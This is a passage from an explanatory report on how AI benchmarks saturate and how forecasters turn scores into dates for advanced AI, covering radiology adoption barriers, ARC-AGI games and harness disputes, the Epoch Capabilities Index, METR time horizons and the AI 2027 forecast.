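| Sweden (MASAI, randomised) | 5.0 | 6.4 | 44% |
| Germany (PRAIM, 463,094 women, not randomised) | 5.7 | 6.7 | not given |
| Denmark (one region) | 7.0 | 8.2 | 33.5% |
| United Kingdom (GEMINI) | not given | about 1 more (10.4%) | up to 31% |

Most of the Swedish saving came from dropping the second radiologist. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, so each needed an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to drop. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the saving also depends on how many mammograms the operators choose to send to two readers.

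Doctors don't always benefit from a good model. In a trial with written cases, physicians scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez also cites a study of doctors who had routinely used AI in colonoscopies. When they later worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Other changes over the period could explain the drop, but any loss of skill matters if doctors are meant to catch the machine's mistakes.

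### What would hold back a perfect reader

Wider tests and better models can address missed findings, poor performance at unfamiliar hospitals and false confidence. Radiologists would still have some protection from being replaced even if the software never misread a scan.

US law and insurance require doctors to be involved in reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading, however accurate the software is. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves software that assists a doctor if it performs as well as existing products. If the software works alone, its maker must also prove that it will reject scans it isn't competent to read. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few systems approved to work alone. It may be used only on adults who haven't already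 been diagnosed with the disease, and it must reject poor photographs. Mousa reports that many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Perfectly accurate software could eventually satisfy the FDA and the insurers, but only a change of policy would remove the payment rule.

*Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* argues that radiology is a poor guide to jobs that lack these barriers. Its author had a language model pick ten radiology products and found that patients could not legally use any of them on their own. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the FDA's rules.

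Radiologists do more than interpret images. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time on interpretation. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Radiologists who work remotely may spend nearly all their time interpreting images, so the average share across the profession could be higher.

This protects jobs less than it seems to. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would need only 64% as many radiologists. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that doctors would spend the time they saved on their other tasks, but somebody would have to want that extra work and pay for it. To keep every radiologist busy, the volume of scans, and of the work that comes with them, would have to grow by a factor of

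$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.36} \approx 1.56$$

Demand can grow by 56%. In the early 2000s, US hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made reading faster. At Vancouver General in Canada, the same change raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, partly because quicker results made doctors more willing to order them and partly because scanners improved. But demand may not always grow that fast. The 25% rise in caseload since 2018 would offset less than half of the work a perfect reader could take over.

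### Typists, moderators and taxi drivers

Machines have taken over far more of the work in transcription, where the test came close to measuring the product customers buy. Microsoft's 2016 test compared its software with an ordinary transcription service on telephone calls, and that service sells transcripts. Typists need no medical licence, and customers can usually correct a wrong word easily. Software now routinely writes video captions and notes of office meetings.

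Much of the speech that machines transcribe would never have been given to a typist. Careful human transcription, like that in IBM's test, takes many times as long as the conversation itself, so it is far too expensive for a weekly staff meeting. The share of transcripts that machines produce is therefore larger than the share of typists they have replaced.

The figures for content moderation are firmer but present the same difficulty. According to Mousa, machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. If people had to make all of Facebook's decisions at their present pace, the company would need about 17 times as many moderators. It would probably leave most posts unchecked rather than hire that many. The platforms can tolerate mistakes because restoring a wrongly deleted post is easier than undoing the harm from a missed cancer.

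Driving is closer to radiology in how much harm a mistake can do. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has since reached about 450,000 driverless trips a week. If a human driver makes 100 trips a week, that is the work of about 4,500 drivers.

Part of the delay comes from how rare serious crashes are. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate per mile is $r$, the chance of driving $n$ miles without a fatal accident is about $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when

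$$n \approx \frac{3}{r} = \frac{3}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} = 250 \text{ million miles}$$

A company would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. At 450,000 trips a week and five miles a trip, that would take about two years. Test photographs could not replace this driving, because a car that recognises 99.9% of pedestrians would score almost perfectly and still be far too dangerous to use. But once regulators accept a driverless car, it can run without a driver, whereas a US hospital still needs a radiologist's signature.

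### Is only the use of AI lagging?

People who expect general capability soon can reply that slow adoption doesn't mean the technology is less capable. Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the head of New York City's public hospitals said "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if the rules allowed it. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* argues that Hinton misjudged the labour market but was right that machines would equal or surpass doctors' performance.

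The reply is correct about employment. Payment rules and rising demand would have kept radiologists in work even if Hinton had been right about the machines, so the number of radiologists is weak evidence against him. But his forecast about reading scans was also too early. The five-year deadline passed in 2021, and in late 2025 the best general model still scored 51% on the first version of RadLE, compared with 83% for radiologists. By mid-2026 a model had nearly matched radiologists' accuracy on hard cases, but not their skill at identifying which cases to hand over. The hospital chief also claimed that AI is better than people at spotting breast cancer. MASAI can't confirm that, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

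Radiologists' continued employment is evidence against general capability in machines if hospitals need them because software can't advise a surgeon or supervise a difficult scan, since general capability includes such tasks by definition. It implies nothing about what machines can do if hospitals keep radiologists only because the law requires their signature. Herpfer likewise predicts that most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run unless AI makes a "quantum leap" to AGI. Employment figures don't distinguish between these reasons. A more informative measure would be the share of a radiologist's week that software could handle without correction if the law allowed it.

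## Are human tasks running out, or only cheap ways of testing them?

Cheap tests are running out faster than human tasks are. Experts now seldom beat machines on short written questions with a clear right answer. People still do better on some tasks that involve pictures, and probably on some that take weeks or need a human judge, but these cost more to test and the results are less certain. Expensive tests don't always last either. ARC-AGI-3 involved setting up a game studio and trying out games on 486 people, and a machine got a near-perfect score less than six months after the launch.

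### Four ways to build a harder test

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the formula that most reasoning tests used to follow. The questions were text only, the answers were easy to grade, an expert needed several hours at most, and experts did better than machines. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fits this formula and no longer separates the best models. Six leading models scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on it in the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of the four conditions.

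Adding pictures is the easiest change to make. At a staff retreat, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the manual first uses each part. The best models scored about 40%. People seemed to need well under half an hour, though the team checked this only roughly. Epoch AI thinks one person can still build an interesting test of this kind in a week, but the test may not stay difficult for long. The best score on Epoch AI's other IKEA test, which involves faulty assembly, nearly tripled in ten months.

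Longer tasks cost more to test. Some tests are longer only because they give models more to read, and scores on these are already rising fast. On GraphWalks, one such test, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored less than 40%. Epoch AI is more interested in tasks where the work itself is long, such as playing a series of *Magic: The Gathering* card games and trying to improve from one to the next, or writing a compiler (a program that translates code for the computer) as good as the ones people use. OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, is a partial step toward such tasks. Astra spends about 40 minutes on each task and scores 72.6%, with credit for partly finished work.

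If each task took a person a week, having five people each attempt the same 20 tasks would require 100 weeks of paid work. The result would still be rough, because the score of a model that completed half of the tasks would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

Benchmarks could test essays, designs and research if they didn't have to be easy to grade. Epoch AI suggests using contests in which people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI models' solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Models could also submit papers to a conference or stories to a competition. Such contests produce verdicts rather than percentages, and these depend on the taste of a few judges. A language model can grade free answers much more cheaply, but its mistakes affect the result. Humanity's Sixth Sense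 is graded this way, and the best score on it is Astra's 53.6%.

A test can also include tasks beyond what experts can do. PostTrainBench measures how well AI systems can further train other models. Its human reference score is 51.1%, but machines' scores can keep rising past that. A test on which experts no longer lead can't show that people do better, so only the other three changes can delay the point at which human tasks run out.

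Models still fail some cheap written tests. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one school mathematics problem from GSM8K, which people also get wrong, and some models advised walking rather than driving to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI's impression is that such errors are getting harder to find. On SimpleBench, which tries to measure them systematically, models came close to the average human score within a year and a half.

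### Testing how fast a system learns

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet made a more radical proposal, to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill instead of how well it performs one it already has. AlphaGo, for example, became superhuman at Go, but only through enormous practice. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In principle, developers can't use up a test of learning by training on it, because every task is new.

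Each puzzle in his first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow one hidden rule. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains hollow shapes and the second contains the same shapes filled in red. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second. The rules require only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

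ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The foundation tested them on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle could be solved. This shows that some people can solve each puzzle, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how scores on both versions rose. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of version 1 with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best entry scored 53.5% by training further on each puzzle's examples before answering. The 2025 winner, built on a small model, solved 24% of version 2. Large models that reason at length before answering have done much better, and Astra now scores 98.5% on version 1 and 95.0% on version 2.

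The foundation credits these models with some real ability to handle new problems, but it also suspects that they were trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve such puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of these, a puzzle can be new to the model and still closely resemble many it has solved. A high score then shows skill at ARC puzzles rather than the general ability to handle new problems, which Chollet wanted to measure.

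The foundation's evidence for this comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test gives colours as numbers, and the model had no key to them, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC uses. Its training data therefore almost certainly included ARC puzzles, but this doesn't show how much they contributed to its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. They made the 110 hidden games harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

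The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ moves and the machine takes $a$, the score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a small bonus for beating the baseline. Thinking is free, because only moves that act on the game count. A machine that needs twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes only a fifteenth of the score. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves. A model that completed only the first level of every game, at that limit, would score

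$$\frac{1}{15} \times \left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^2 \approx 0.3\%$$

The leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at the launch, so they were barely getting past the introduction.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for each level is a slightly better than median result among those who completed it, such as the third best of five. At launch, the baseline was the second-best result of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. The same model scored 0.50% in the foundation's April 2026 paper, which uses the easier baseline.

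The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, which is easy to misread as a typical person's score. Alberto tells his newsletter readers in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI, which benefits from a low human figure, estimated from published game logs that the average tester scored 48%. Someone who finished every level but used 44% more moves than the baseline would score 48%, so the estimate doesn't mean that people failed half the games.

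The table shows the scores under the foundation's standard test conditions.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra from the foundation's tests, 62.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI announced the higher score. The scores differ because the tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use.

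The standard harness is the same for every company's models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the record of play and any notes the model wrote in its reply. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest part. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most about 42 pictures. The harness that produced 99.9% keeps the private reasoning between moves and summarises old material instead of deleting it.

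| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's context management, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness, where it mainly lacked memory. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

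OpenAI had made this case in July, when the same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. It argues that scores from the standard harness partly reflect the harness itself, and that customers use models with both settings on. ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares all models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

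TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread after the launch. OpenAI's table had put the two numbers in one row and explained the difference in a footnote. Under the same conditions, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The higher score is the fairer one to compare with people's, since the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The foundation had good reason to distrust other harnesses. One built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but the model still scored 0% with it on another, so the harness apparently contained strategies that worked only on some games. But OpenAI's two settings contain no such strategies, and they helped on games that OpenAI had not seen.

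ARC Prize took the Duke result as evidence that models could read the grids well enough and failed for other reasons. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims instead that perception, rather than planning, determines performance on the test. Opus 4.6's success on one game shows only that it could read that game.

### Why a near-perfect score is not proof

Astra, at maximum effort and with OpenAI's context management, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had wrongly expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people even after they could solve the games. Astra's result is the best evidence so far that a model can learn something unfamiliar quickly.

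However, the score counts only moves, not the money spent. The 55 hidden games in this test cost about $340 each to run on Astra, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The score also doesn't reflect how much a model practised before the test. OpenAI says the two settings weren't aimed at ARC-AGI-3, but that assurance doesn't cover Astra's training, and outsiders can't check whether that training included similar games.

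Chollet said at the launch that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize still holds that view, but says that Astra's score doesn't prove AGI, because the games are small, their rules never involve chance and each has a fixed goal. Under Chollet's definition, an AGI must be able to learn such games as efficiently as people do, but a system that can do so may still be unable to learn a trade, where goals are vague and other people react. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended invention and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

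### Do other precautions make tests last?

Keeping the questions secret prevents models from memorising the answers. But models still learned to do well on the first two ARC tests, whose official puzzles were hidden, because they could practise on similar ones. Akhtar and colleagues also found no benefit from secrecy, although only four of their benchmarks were private.

Larger tests can detect smaller differences. Under the usual statistical criterion, it takes about 190 questions to tell a model that scores 60% from one that scores 50%, and about 3,300 to tell 96% from 95%. More questions therefore help to rank models with similar scores, but they don't make the test harder for models that have reached the ceiling.

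Experts can write harder questions, and Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age. But experts also wrote FrontierMath Tier 4, which lasted 14 months. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score in OpenAI's launch table is 65.0%, by Claude Fable 5.1 with tools.

Renewing the questions is more promising. Akhtar and colleagues recommend it, and they list Dynabench, where people keep adding examples that current models get wrong, among the tests that have resisted saturation. But this was their judgement of a few cases, and they didn't test it statistically. LiveBench regularly renews its questions, yet its leading models still ended up with similar scores.

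Replacing a benchmark's tasks with newer ones can give models room to improve again. ExploitBench, a computer security test, measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on the original version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from flaws found in the previous three months, and the scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%. The models may have remembered some of the older flaws from training, or the new ones may be harder.

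After each renewal, somebody has to measure a new human baseline. The new scores can't continue the old series, so a fall from 100% to 39% doesn't mean Astra got worse. Even without renewal, published scores can shift with the test conditions. TNW reports that in OpenAI's launch post, the FrontierMath score of a competing model, Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

### When people can't do or grade the task

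A deeper reason for the fear is that these remedies may only delay the point at which machines could keep improving without anyone being able to measure it. Suppose a test is so hard that every expert scores zero, while one machine scores 30% and the next 60%. Both are better than people, so comparing them with the human baseline gives no further information. If people can't check the answers either, the machines' scores also become unreliable, because a judge who can't recognise a right answer may reward whichever one sounds most convincing.

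Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Epoch AI has collected mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose proposed solutions a computer can check. There may never be enough of these problems for the percentage solved to be meaningful, so Epoch AI treats each as a case study.

Some problems also come with their own measure of progress. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. Anyone can see that 186 is better than 240, although checking the proof still takes experts.

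Optimisation tasks more regularly provide a scale that extends beyond human performance. AlgoTune measures how much AI systems can speed up programs for numerical calculation. If the best human version of a program takes ten seconds, one machine's version takes five and another's takes two, we can still rank the machines by running time, even though both beat the human version. The time saved also has practical value, and there will always be some resource worth saving.

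This works only where a program or a measurement can settle the result. Neither can settle whether legal advice was sound or a novel is good, so people have to keep judging those tasks for as long as they can tell better work from worse. A faster program also shows only which machine has improved, not how close machines are to matching people across ordinary tasks.

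## How is saturation turned into a date for advanced AI?

A saturated benchmark shows only what machines can do now, so forecasters who want a date for advanced AI must also assume how fast machines will keep improving and what level of skill would count as advanced. Some extrapolate the scores on a single test, and others combine many tests into an index or measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. The forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, estimates when one benchmark will saturate and then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out.

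### Extending one curve

The simplest forecast needs two dated scores, a human baseline and a shape for the curve. A straight line is a poor choice, because it eventually passes 100%. Forecasters usually prefer a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S and flattens as it nears the ceiling. It becomes a straight line if we convert each score $p$ to its log-odds:

$$\ell(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the steps from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% each add 1.

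On ClockBench, the clock-reading test, the best model scored 13.3% when the test launched in September 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, and 50.6% in March 2026. The log-odds of these scores are −1.87 and 0.02. People score 90.7%, which is 2.28. The monthly gain and the time left after March 2026 are therefore

$$\frac{0.02 - (-1.87)}{6} \approx 0.32, \qquad \frac{2.28 - 0.02}{0.32} \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

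On this calculation, models should match people at reading clocks in October 2026, and the best model should have scored about 87% by mid-September. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) gives the actual best score as 66.7%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was already available in July, but its score is also below the 78% that the line gives for that month.

Part of the error comes from the starting point. The test was re-run after its launch, and the 50.6% comes from the re-run. An earlier leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, gives re-run scores for older models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led at launch with 13.3%, scored 18.9% in the re-run, and GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so if the chat version on the leaderboard dates from then, the best score in September 2025 was about 33% rather than 13.3%.

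| Score used for September 2025 | Line's value for September 2026 | Date models match people |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, at launch) | 87% | October 2026 |
| 18.9% (the same model, re-run) | 82% | December 2026 |
| 32.8% (GPT-5 Chat, re-run) | 68% | September 2027 |

The value in the last row is within two points of the actual score. The method may have worked reasonably well once both scores came from the same test, but one close value is weak evidence. Changing only the starting score moves the date by eleven months.

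These dates apply only to clock reading. Developers can generate as many labelled clock faces as they like, as Illingworth points out, so they can improve this skill without improving anything else. *Time Wizard* describes a specialist clock-reading model that was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 photographs. The specialist beat Claude Opus 5 by 44 percentage points at reading the time to within a minute. Yet Opus 5 had scored nearly four times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar games.

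### Putting many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the ceiling of any single test by joining tests of different difficulty, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

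$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. Suppose every $\alpha_b$ is 1. An old model scores 50% on an easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the same test, which puts it 2 units higher. The newer model also scores 27% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 1 unit above the model's capability. A third model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that test's difficulty and 4 units above the old model.

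The formula gives the third model 98% on the easy test, and a model 1 unit better would get 99%. The easy test barely distinguishes them, but on the hard test they would score 73% and 88%. The index can therefore keep measuring progress after models reach the ceiling of any one benchmark, as long as somebody keeps adding harder tests and running some of the same models on both old and new ones.

The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, Epoch AI therefore fixes two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

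In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best model's score on its index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later estimate, using data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scores 167.

To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose the score at which AI counts as advanced. At 14.5 points a year, the best model would reach 180 in about 11 months, 200 in a little over two years and 250 in nearly six. Raising the threshold by 10 points delays the date by eight months, whereas changing the rate from 15 to 14 points a year delays the date for a threshold of 200 by only two.

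The index contains no such threshold. The level of a human expert does not easily supply one, because people and models find different tests hard, as they did with ARC-AGI's puzzles. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* adds human baselines and scores each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. This describes people better, but a forecaster then needs four thresholds and four trends.

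There is also no reason to think that 10 points mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. The index could therefore rise by a steady 14 points a year while progress in what people can use the models for speeds up or slows down.

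The index is more reliable for predicting scores on tests it already includes. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. At the current rate, models would go from 10% to 90% in about eight months on a benchmark with a steep curve, where that rise takes 10 index points, and in nearly three years on one with a shallow curve, where it takes 40. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also proposes using the index to watch for a sudden acceleration, which might occur if AI systems took over AI research.

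### Measuring tasks by their length

METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, and most of the tasks are in software. METR uses this measure because a month of work is easier to picture than an index value of 200.

METR first pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

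$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when $t = h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) note in *Timelines Forecast* that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the horizon about fivefold in METR's data. A one-hour horizon at 50% success therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with an hour's work. Such a model would succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and, because the success curve is symmetrical, 20% of the time on five-hour tasks.

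The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. The points have roughly followed exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time $T$, so the wait until models reach a horizon $H$ from today's $h_0$ is

$$T \times \log_2\frac{H}{h_0}$$

In its first report, in March 2025, METR estimated the doubling time $T$ at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and three and a half months for 2024 onwards. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, found 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

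The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours, and applies three of these rates.

| Doubling time | One week (40 hours) | One month (160 hours) | One year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | early 2027 | spring 2028 | mid-2030 |
| 4 months | September 2026 | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 89 days | summer 2026 | early 2027 | late 2027 |

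The forecaster still has to decide which column counts as advanced AI, and the dates in the last column differ by two and a half years between rows. The fastest row relies on a trend based on few models. The slowest row has the most data, but most of it comes from models that are now obsolete.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four shapes of growth fit the measurements equally well. The 95% range for reaching a horizon of 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 if growth is exponential, and July 2028 to March 2032 if it is faster than exponential. The measurements cover horizons from seconds to hours, so they can't show whether growth will speed up between horizons of a week and a year.

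*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic fit almost guarantees the steady trend, because a new model that solves one more task will tend to fall on the trend line. The fit does determine how METR converts extra successes into hours, but the trend would have flattened if new models had stopped solving more tasks. The essay's stronger objection is that developers actively try to improve on this kind of task, so horizons may grow faster on METR's tasks than on others.

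#### When the models outran the tasks

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the longest tasks in METR's collection take people about 30 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, so even if the doubling time were known to be four months, the date for any target would be uncertain by about 15 months.

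METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14½ hours to 8 or 20. Statistical choices also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% reduction delays a forecast by only about five weeks, so the shortage of long tasks is the larger problem.

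In spring 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon to be "at least 16 hours". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The method was meant to avoid the saturation seen in ordinary benchmarks, and for a while it did, because its tasks range in length from seconds to many hours. But its scale extends only as far as its longest tasks. Near that limit, METR's error bars widen until they include almost any recent rate of progress, whereas an ordinary benchmark's scores bunch together near the ceiling.

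Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do such a task.

### Adding what the benchmark leaves out

In the forecast behind *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic tried to date the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Lifland and Jurkovic made one forecast by extending METR's time horizons, but Lifland gave more weight to another method, which they call "benchmarks and gaps".

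Lifland and Jurkovic start with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks such as making a program run faster or training a model. Each task's score keeps rising as the solution improves. They used five of the seven tasks. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and submit the best one.

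They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they expected the best person to average. The term usually refers to a benchmark's ceiling, which they assumed was about 2.0. They fitted a logistic curve with that ceiling to the record scores, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026.

The date depends more on the assumed ceiling than Lifland and Jurkovic's test suggests. Moving the ceiling up or down by 0.25 shifts the date by about half a year, which they took as a sign that the result was stable. But with a ceiling below 1.5, the curve would never reach 1.5. The record was still 0.6, well short of the midpoint of the assumed curve, and it is hard to tell from scores that early where an S-shaped curve will level off.

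The forecasters then replaced the curve's date with their own judgement. After seeing the same curve, Lifland gave an 80% range for saturation of September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave one of August 2025 to November 2026.

#### Seven gaps

A system that matches the best people on RE-Bench may still be unable to do an engineer's job, because the tasks are short and come with a score to aim for. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied separate estimates. The table gives the median estimates.

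| Gap | What the system must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | finish projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | change code in files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | handle several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
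| Specialisation | do the exact work of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | run in enough copies, fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | whatever the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are rough, because medians of such lopsided estimates don't add up exactly. The curve reaches saturation sometime in 2026, 9 to 20 months after April 2025. At a constant pace of progress, the gaps would therefore account for 62% to 89% of the total wait across the three sets of estimates.

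The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which shortens the time needed to close the gaps. Lifland's median date was December 2028, 44 months after publication. If saturation came in 2026, closing the gaps would still take 24 to 35 of those months, more than half.

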